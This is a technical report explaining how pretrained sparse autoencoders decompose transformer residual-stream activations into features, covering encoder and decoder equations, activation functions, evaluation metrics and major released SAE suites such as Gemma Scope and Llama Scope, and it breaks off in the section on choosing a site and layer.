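# Using pretrained sparse autoencoders to interpret transformer activations

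## What a pretrained sparse autoencoder is and why people reuse one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to make the model's internal state easier to read. Partway through its computation, a language model represents each piece of text as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE approximates each vector as a weighted sum of perhaps a hundred directions, drawn from a set of tens of thousands or sometimes millions. Researchers can then try to work out what each of the directions used stands for. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs through the computations inside it. A pretrained SAE is one that someone has already trained and published for others to use as is.

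### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (26 in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. A final step then turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

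The attention and MLP parts each compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After three layers, for example, it is the embedding plus three attention outputs and three MLP outputs. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. The residual stream activation, x, is this sum for one token at one layer. It is a vector of n numbers, where n ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

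Everything that one layer passes to a later one goes through the residual stream, so it is an obvious place to look. But the stream is crowded, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already added their output. The individual numbers in x don't help with interpretation either, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every position.

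### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons, the individual units of an MLP, look like better candidates because each neuron's value passes through its own nonlinear function, so rotating the space would change the model. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

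The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to fit five artificial input properties into two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

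This arrangement gets much easier with more dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles aren't exact, the presence of one concept adds a little noise, called interference, along the directions of others. If each concept is rare, few of them occur together and the noise stays tolerable. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a language model that works this way would represent far more than n concepts, each with a direction that stays the same across all inputs, and only a few of them would be present on any one input.

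It is less certain that large models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because a neuron can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty in that case and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

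Because of that argument, and because attempts to train models with clean neurons had failed, Bricken and colleagues turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if superposition doesn't fully describe how the model represents things.

### The dictionary and its training objective

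Suppose that x is a sum of a few directions from a large set. There are only n known numbers and many more than n unknown coefficients, so endless combinations fit. Requiring nearly all the coefficients to be zero narrows them down. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is still intractable in general, and an SAE is a fast approximation. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in using a rough method, because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself can't use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLPs.

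An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns x into a sparse feature vector z, whose m coefficients are nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each of its m directions by the corresponding coefficient and adds the results to give the reconstruction, x̂. Because m is larger than n, the set of directions is an overcomplete dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes dictionaries of 73,728 directions trained for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 of those directions are in use on the average token.

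Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, over hundreds of millions or billions of activations, to make the average of one quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error: the differences between the n numbers in x and those in x̂, squared and added up. S(z) is a sparsity penalty. In the SAEs of 2023 it was the sum of the coefficients, and in some later ones it is simply the count of those above zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for a shorter list. (One popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.)

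Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term measures whether the directions mean anything to people. The activations are unlabeled, and an SAE whose directions made no sense to people would score just as well as an interpretable one if it rebuilt x as accurately from equally few directions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case, where an SAE with unlimited directions could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct each perfectly with a single active feature, but the result would have no structure. The hope is that at realistic sizes, the most accurate way to rebuild activations from few parts is to use the parts the model itself uses.

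This is an empirical assumption, and it can be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) cited theory, as well as experiments in which a very similar objective recovered the true directions behind artificial data. But Korznikov and colleagues note that such experiments typically used dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions, while in practice the ratio is more like 32 to 256. They ran a harder test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, where about 20 directions were active at once and most were rare. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally pass as decent reconstruction. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, which keeps only the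 k largest coefficients, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common. These percentages don't carry over to real SAEs, because artificial vectors aren't language-model activations, but they show that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right parts.

### Features and concepts

In this report, a feature is one of the m units of an SAE, with its coefficient and its encoder and decoder directions. A concept is a property that people can name, such as "written in Korean" or "mentions a bridge". The literature often uses "feature" for both, so some researchers call the SAE's unit a "latent". Every unit of a trained SAE is a feature, but it may not track any concept.

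The features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries are in arbitrary order, so the first five give a fair idea of how much they vary. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a description of each from examples of text that activated it, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text (1 would be a perfect correlation). A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. A feature described as "the number '5'" scored 0.57, though it also responded weakly to personal names. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a slightly negative correlation. A low score may mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no simple meaning.

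Features also don't correspond one to one with concepts. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that fires on apostrophes, though not all of them, and two others that fire on apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't".

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Sparse dictionary learning, the mathematics behind SAEs, dates to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. Its use on language models grew quickly from the autumn of 2023, when two papers appeared a few weeks apart. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their features were easier to describe, by automated scoring, than single dimensions, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, although this advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. Bricken and colleagues studied an even smaller model,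 a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, in far more detail. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from its MLP.

It was unclear whether this approach would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in images as well as text, and more weakly to similar bridges and tourist attractions. However, 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported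 a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens, in which only 7% of the features were dead.

Both models were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't run the SAEs on their own text. Gao and colleagues did release a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model. Google DeepMind's release later in 2024 made reuse routine.

### Why people share weights

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published more than 400 SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, covering every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B version. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes). Few university groups could take on a project of that size. The successor suite for Gemma 3 needed about five times the storage,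 110 petabytes according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), though that figure also covers related tools that imitate an MLP's computation instead of copying an activation.

These numbers are for whole suites. Training one SAE for one layer of a small model is practical. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single A100, a standard data-centre chip, for 500 million tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also reports about 12 hours, but for 1.5 billion tokens on a newer H100. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports higher figures, with 116 A100-hours for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 352 for one layer of another model of similar size.

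The case for reuse gets stronger as a project grows. Someone who doesn't know in advance which layer matters needs SAEs for many layers, ideally at several levels of sparsity. Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting those variants. Training that many at Korznikov and colleagues' rate would take 24,000 chip-hours, and each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on at least eight times as many tokens as theirs. Training also goes wrong easily. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Sharing a published SAE is useful even when training a private one would take little compute, because everyone who loads it gets the same feature under the same number and can check or build on other groups' labels. New releases continue to appear, including *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which has SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models.

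### Working without training

Using a pretrained SAE "without training" means leaving its encoder and decoder weights unchanged. Researchers can still run any text through the language model, encode the activations and see which features are active. They can also search the dictionary for features associated with a topic or behaviour, or change a feature's coefficient and continue the model's computation from the edited activation.

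Fitting a small classifier on a pretrained SAE's coefficients also counts as reusing it, since the SAE itself doesn't change. Gao and colleagues did something similar with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer, fitting only a scale and an offset per feature.

Using a pretrained SAE here means keeping its weights fixed, which rules out even small updates. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead took SAEs trained on the base models and continued training them on chat responses. With fixed weights, a user can't do this, add features or revive dead ones. Whoever trained the SAE has already chosen the layer, training text, dictionary size and sparsity. If the SAE never learned a feature for some concept, a user won't find one by searching the dictionary, and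 rare concepts are probably the most likely to be missing.

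## How an activation becomes a sparse feature vector and is rebuilt from it

With its weights fixed, a pretrained SAE does two calculations for each activation, first in the encoder and then in the decoder:

z = φ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + W_dec z = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

### The encoder and decoder, term by term

The encoder first subtracts the decoder bias, b_dec, from x. This bias is a vector of n numbers learned in training, and it serves as a baseline, so the coefficients describe only how x differs from it. The encoder then multiplies x − b_dec by the encoder matrix, W_enc, which has m rows and n columns. Row j is the encoder direction w_j, and the multiplication takes the dot product of every row with x − b_dec. Adding the encoder bias, b_enc, which has one constant per feature, gives the pre-activation of each feature j, w_j · (x − b_dec) + b_enc,j.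 Finally, the activation function φ sets most pre-activations to zero, which leaves z. In an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, where n is 2,304, W_enc holds about 38 million numbers.

The decoder matrix W_dec has n rows and m columns, and column j is the decoder direction d_j. The decoder has no activation function, so x̂ is exactly the sum of b_dec and a contribution z_j d_j from each active feature. Adding the reconstruction error r to x̂ gives back x.

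Some released SAEs seem to skip the subtraction of b_dec in the encoder. Often this is only bookkeeping, because

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

and the part in brackets is the same for every input. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with the subtraction and then folded it into the encoder bias. Anyone who subtracts b_dec again when using them shifts every pre-activation by −w_j · b_dec, which can turn features on or off without any error message. The decoder adds b_dec in both versions.

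During training, the same team also divided all activations at a given site by one fixed number, s, so that their mean squared norm was 1. Afterwards they rescaled the SAE's parameters so that users could feed in raw activations. With ReLU or JumpReLU (both explained below), this only requires multiplying both biases and any thresholds by s, which makes every coefficient s times larger.

This only works when s is the same for every token. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small needs layer-normalised input, meaning that each vector has its own mean subtracted and is then divided by its own standard deviation. Because these values vary between tokens, no constant can replace them, and a user has to normalise each activation before encoding it and reverse the step on x̂.

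### Translating between notations

Papers disagree about nearly every symbol in these equations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Google DeepMind write f(x) for the coefficients. Three papers from 2026 show how much else can differ: Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*

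| | Activation | Coefficients | Dimensions, features | Decoder direction of feature j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used here | x | z | n, m | column j of W_dec |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind | x | f(x) | n, M | column j of W_dec |
| Zhang and colleagues | h | z | d, p | column j of D |
| Mendoza-Smith | h | x | m, n | column j of W_dec |
| Liu and Deng | x | z | d_model, d_sae | row j of W_dec |

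Mendoza-Smith's notation is the easiest to misread, because x means the coefficients and m and n are swapped. Liu and Deng write x as a row vector on the left, so z = φ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec. Their matrices are transposed, so encoder directions are columns and decoder directions are rows. This layout is common in code.

Feature j's decoder direction is row j of W_dec if the stored matrix has m rows, and column j if it has m columns. Because m is usually much larger than n, the matrix's shape shows which case applies. The shape printed in a paper is less reliable. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give W_dec as M-by-n, although it must be n-by-M for their own equation to work.

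### Activation functions

ReLU, the activation function in the SAEs of 2023, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its weakness is that it keeps even small positive pre-activations that only reflect overlap with another feature's direction. A negative encoder bias can bring these to zero, but it also lowers every genuine coefficient by the same amount.

The sparsity penalty on the sum of the coefficients has a similar effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a single feature whose coefficient c should be 1. Training minimises (1 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the SAE learns to output 0.5, an underestimate they call "shrinkage". The released weights retain this shrinkage even though the penalty applies only during training.

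JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, θ_j. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero, so weak overlap doesn't activate a feature, and an active feature keeps its full strength. Both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAEs calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, but the two calculations share weights in a way that makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

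TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, without using a threshold. The kept values can be negative, though Mendoza-Smith found that his trained SAEs almost never selected negative ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed k may be too small for a complicated input and too large for a simple one. The same pre-activation value can also be kept on one token and set to zero on another, depending on the values of the other features.

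BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens by keeping the B·k largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens. This works in training, but at inference it would make a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch, so BatchTopK SAEs switch to an estimated threshold. A natural estimate is the smallest pre-activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The SAE then acts as a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all features.

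One can convert a plain TopK SAE in the same way, by running it on sample text and choosing the threshold that leaves k features active on average. This changes the encoder slightly, since the number of active features now varies from token to token and each feature's coefficient depends only on its own pre-activation. The average matches k only for text like the sample, so a threshold chosen on web pages may leave more or fewer features active on code. Anyone comparing results needs to know whether the published numbers come from the original TopK encoder or the converted one.

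### A worked example

An SAE with two dimensions and three features is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Both biases are zero, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each w_j equals d_j. The activation is x = (1.3, 1.6).

The pre-activations are 1.3 for feature 1, 1.6 for feature 2, and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06 for feature 3. What happens next depends on φ:

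| Activation function | z | x̂ | Length of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.3, 1.6, 2.06) | (2.536, 3.248) | 2.06 |
| ReLU with an encoder bias of −1.7 | (0, 0, 0.36) | (0.216, 0.288) | 1.70 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.7 | (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.236, 1.648) | 0.08 |
| TopK with k = 2 | (0, 1.6, 2.06) | (1.236, 3.248) | 1.65 |

Plain ReLU keeps all three features and produces a reconstruction roughly twice x, because features 1 and 2 already rebuild x perfectly and feature 3 adds nearly all of it again. A bias of −1.7 removes features 1 and 2 but also shrinks feature 3 from 2.06 to 0.36. JumpReLU applies the same cutoff without the shrinkage, so its reconstruction is off by only 0.08. TopK would give the same reconstruction with k = 1, but with k = 2 it would also keep feature 2.

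BatchTopK needs a threshold because the features it keeps for a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose a second token has activation (0.3, 0), which gives pre-activations of 0.3, 0 and 0.18. With k = 1 and both tokens in one batch, BatchTopK keeps the two largest of the six values, 2.06 and 1.6. Both belong to the first token, so the second gets no features. If the first token were encoded alone, it would keep only feature 3.

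### Why a coefficient is not a projection

The coefficient z_j is how much of d_j the decoder adds when it rebuilds x. It can differ from the projection d_j · x, even when encoder and decoder directions are identical. In the example, the projection of x on d_1 is 1.3, but the JumpReLU SAE gives feature 1 a coefficient of zero. Since d_3 has a dot product of 0.6 with d_1 and 0.8 with d_2, anything along d_3 also has a projection on the other two, and adding up all three projections counts it more than once. The coefficients have to divide the vector between the features, because the directions scaled by them are meant to add up to x − b_dec.

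In most trained SAEs, the encoder directions also differ from the decoder directions. Google DeepMind initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, then let the two diverge during training. Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder directions remain closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs, but the difference can be useful. Suppose feature 3 is common and feature 1 is rare. Replacing w_1 = (1, 0) with (1, −0.75) keeps feature 1's pre-activation at 1 for d_1 but reduces it to 0 for d_3. For x = (1.3, 1.6), it drops from 1.3 to 0.1.

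However, the new w_1 has a dot product of −0.75 with d_2, so the encoder now underestimates feature 1 whenever features 1 and 2 are active together. In two dimensions, no nonzero w_1 can be at right angles to both d_2 and d_3. More generally, when there are more features than dimensions, an encoder direction can't cancel the overlap with every other feature, and training can at best find a compromise that works for the most common combinations.

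### The scale of a coefficient

The size of a feature's coefficient is meaningful only relative to the length of its decoder direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues express this as D_j z_j = (c D_j)(z_j / c), where D_j is the decoder direction of feature j and z_j is its coefficient. For example, doubling the direction's length and halving the coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the SAE is trained with a penalty on coefficient size, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, without making the coefficients any sparser. Many training methods prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, which makes z_j the length of the vector that feature j adds to the reconstruction.

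If a released SAE's decoder directions don't have unit length, z_j‖d_j‖ is the value to compare across features. One can build this into the weights by dividing d_j by its length and multiplying w_j, the feature's encoder bias and any threshold by that length. This leaves x̂ unchanged for ReLU and JumpReLU. For TopK, it can change which features are among the k largest, so the rescaling should be done after the encoder has selected them.

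Even when feature directions have unit length, coefficients from different layers aren't on the same scale. Google DeepMind notes that the norms of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A coefficient of 50 might account for most of the activation at one layer and be negligible at another. Similarly, adding the same amount to a feature's coefficient in two SAEs can disturb the model to very different degrees.

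### Three measurements

L0 is the average number of nonzero coefficients per token. It equals k for a TopK SAE that selects only positive values, and it varies with the text for other types of SAE.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction with a very simple alternative, which is to predict the average activation, x̄, every time:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

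Both means are taken over many tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs x̄ scores 1. An SAE that explains 71% of the variance has an FVU of 0.29. The score can exceed 1, for example when a reconstruction overshoots badly.

Some papers report a relative error that looks similar. Mendoza-Smith divides the length of r by the length of x, which for the JumpReLU SAE in the example gives 0.08 / 2.06, or about 4%. This measure doesn't square the lengths or subtract the average from x. Leaving the average in can make a large difference when all activations share a large component, because the SAE can then lower its error by reproducing that component.

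Splice loss measures how much the reconstruction error worsens the language model's predictions. It is the increase in the model's loss on the same text when x̂ replaces x at the SAE's layer. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.2 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability.

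Many papers instead report loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define as 1 minus the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction divided by the increase from replacing x with zeros. Using zeros usually increases the loss enormously, so this percentage tends to be high. If a model has a loss of 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE and 11 with zeros, then loss recovered is 97.5%, even though an increase of 0.2 is substantial for a language model.

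### Solving for the coefficients afresh

The encoder is one way of finding coefficients for a dictionary, and a user can replace it without touching the decoder. The task is then to find the best reconstruction of one activation from at most k decoder directions:

minimise ‖(x − b_dec) − W_dec z‖², with at most k nonzero entries in z

An exact solution is again intractable in general, but the encoder isn't the only approximation. Mendoza-Smith uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds up the list one feature at a time:

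1. Start with the whole of x − b_dec as the remainder.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product, ignoring sign, with the remainder, and add that feature to the list.
3. Recompute the coefficients of all the features on the list by least squares, so that together they fit x − b_dec as closely as possible.
4. Subtract this fit from x − b_dec to get a new remainder, and repeat until there are k features.

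In the small example, the first round picks feature 3 with a coefficient of 2.06 and leaves a remainder of (0.064, −0.048). That remainder has a dot product of 0.064 with d_1 and −0.048 with d_2, so the second round adds feature 1. Refitting both gives z = (0.1, 0, 2), which rebuilds x exactly. The TopK encoder, also allowed two features, missed by 1.65. (The encoder there was a simple transpose, and a trained one would probably do better.)

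O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the general approach inference-time optimisation. Their version drops the limit of k and, for each input, takes small steps to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients. Such methods often leave many coefficients tiny but nonzero, so L0 depends on the threshold below which coefficients are ignored. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate dictionary with a related step-by-step method, none of its coefficients was exactly zero, and they got an L0 of about 19 by ignoring values below 0.00001.

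A more cautious option keeps the features that the encoder picked and recalculates only their coefficients. Zhang and colleagues did this with released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using non-negative least squares.

### What the one-pass encoder misses

An encoder learns one function that maps any activation to its coefficients, which avoids solving for each activation's coefficients separately. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's coefficients are than the best ones for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

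O'Neill and colleagues proved that the standard encoder, which has one linear step and one nonlinear step, isn't expressive enough to eliminate the gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once. Their proof covers cases in which an ideal method could recover every coefficient. In the example, the three pre-activations all come from the same two numbers, so the third always equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. As a result, no activation can give feature 3 a high pre-activation and the other two low ones, even if feature 3 is the only one present. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be small for the activations that a model actually produces.

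Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. If the grass is wet, it may have rained or someone may have run the sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. This effect is called explaining away. Overlapping features are also rival explanations, so the evidence for one depends on how well the others fit. For features that are either on or off in noisy data, Vafaii and colleagues proved that no single weighted sum of the inputs followed by a fixed function gives the right probability for a feature whose direction partly overlaps another's. Matching pursuit handles this by subtracting the contribution of each feature it has chosen before choosing the next.

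How much the gap matters depends on the quality of the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, inference-time optimisation recovered the true coefficients better than either a standard encoder or a larger neural network. But when the SAE had to learn its dictionary from the data, optimising the coefficients afterwards did about as well as the SAE's own encoder. Vafaii and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which replacing the encoder also failed to make up for a poor dictionary. A better solver can't recover a feature whose direction the SAE got wrong. O'Neill and colleagues didn't use matching pursuit, though, and they say they may have underestimated how much re-solving for the coefficients can help.

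On real language models, re-solving improves reconstruction. Mendoza-Smith found that orthogonal matching pursuit cut the relative error by 15–25% on SAEs for Pythia-70M. On larger SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, it raised loss recovered by 1–12 percentage points. However, these SAEs were unusual in that most entries in each decoder direction were fixed at zero to save storage, and the encoder had to be the transpose of the decoder, so its directions couldn't be adjusted separately to reduce overlap. Both constraints may have increased the gain from re-solving. On SAEs with ordinary decoders for the two larger models, the gain was less than 1 point, but those SAEs had only 240 or 816 features for 2,048 dimensions. Overlap is much easier to avoid with so few features, so this result doesn't show that the gain is small in a typical SAE.

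Matching pursuit is much slower than Mendoza-Smith's encoder. On the same chip, it processed about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with about 1.8 million for the encoder. Matching pursuit is fast enough to examine a few thousand prompts, but searching billions of tokens for examples of a feature would take more than a hundred times as long as with the encoder.

Lower error also doesn't make the new coefficients more correct. In the example, (1.3, 1.6, 0) and (0.1, 0, 2) both rebuild x exactly with two features, and x gives no basis for choosing between them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a sparse solution is unique only if the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar, and that it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet them.

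Zhang and colleagues show that different coefficients can work about equally well in released SAEs too. They recalculated the coefficients using only features that the encoder had already picked, and the new coefficients rebuilt the activations at least as accurately as the encoder's. They then used both sets to edit Llama's activations, trying to switch its preference between "is" and "are". The encoder's coefficients succeeded in 175 of 304 cases. The recalculated ones, scaled so that the edits were equally large overall, lost 11 of those and gained one, so the outcome changed in 12 cases.

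Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger algorithms might find structure the model itself can't use. That concern applies only in part here. Because the dictionary stays the same, re-solving can't add new directions, but it can assign coefficients in a way the model can't compute. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes features harder to understand. In the closest experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained two SAEs on GPT-2 small, one with a standard encoder and one with a larger encoder. Descriptions written by GPT-4o predicted the features' activity better for the larger encoder, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Each encoder had its own dictionary, so the improvement may have come from the directions rather than the coefficients.

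The released encoder is also better suited to everyday use because the labels and example texts published with an SAE normally describe when that encoder activates each feature. Matching pursuit may select a feature that the encoder leaves inactive, and the feature's published label has never been checked against such cases. Re-solving is safer as a way to diagnose poor reconstruction. If it rebuilds an activation much better with the same number of features, the error came from the encoder. If it doesn't, the dictionary probably lacks the directions needed.

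## Choosing a released autoencoder and connecting it to its model

An SAE works only on the kind of activation it learned to reconstruct. Its user has to find a release for the right language model, pick one of several SAEs for the same layer, and capture activations the same way the SAE's developers did. Mistakes in the last step rarely cause an error message, because the encoder returns coefficients for any vector of the right length.

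### The main releases

The table compares six releases. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made Llama Scope, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features and the text that activates them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They promised to release the weights "in the coming months", so anyone planning to use them should check that they are available.

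A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is also trained to respond to users. The site is the vector within each layer that the SAE reconstructs. K means 1,024 features and M means about a million.

| Release | Models | Base or chat | Sites | Layers | Width | L0 | Activation function | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 small | Base | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All 12 | 32K, 128K | 32 | TopK | – |
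| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All 32 | 32K, 128K | About 30–35 (residual stream) | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | – |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Base, plus some for 9B chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP (27B and chat: residual stream only) | All (27B and chat: three) | 16K to 1M | Several per layer and width | JumpReLU | Same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining |
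| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | Residual stream, attention, MLP | All | 16K, 256K (four layers: up to 1M) | 10, 100 (four layers: 10, 50, 150) | JumpReLU | Same mix as Gemma 3's pretraining, then chat responses for the chat models |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B | Residual stream | All | 32K to 128K | 50, 100 | TopK | In-house pretraining data |
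| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | Chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP (8B: residual stream only) | All (8B: layers 0–8) | 16K, 64K (for 1.7B) | 80, 160 (for 1.7B) | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages |

An SAE for a chat model may not have been trained on chat data. He and colleagues trained theirs on activations from chat models running on web pages. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in the markers for user and model turns. Google DeepMind used the Gemma 3 chat models' responses to prompts from two public collections, so Gemma Scope 2 is the most natural choice of the three for studying how a model behaves in conversation.

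There are also many smaller releases, often by one person. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B, among others. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) describes a set of SAEs for comparing types of SAE rather than studying a model. The set covers seven variants, each with three widths and six levels of sparsity, for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

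### Site, layer, width and L0

A residual stream SAE is the usual starting point. An attention or MLP SAE shows only what one part of one layer contributes, which is useful for finding where information enters the stream.

The same site name can refer to different vectors. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs reconstruct the attention heads' outputs before the layer's final matrix combines them, whereas He et al. use the vector after that matrix. So a decoder direction from a Gemma Scope attention SAE is not a direction in the residual stream, and it makes no sense to add it to the stream directly.

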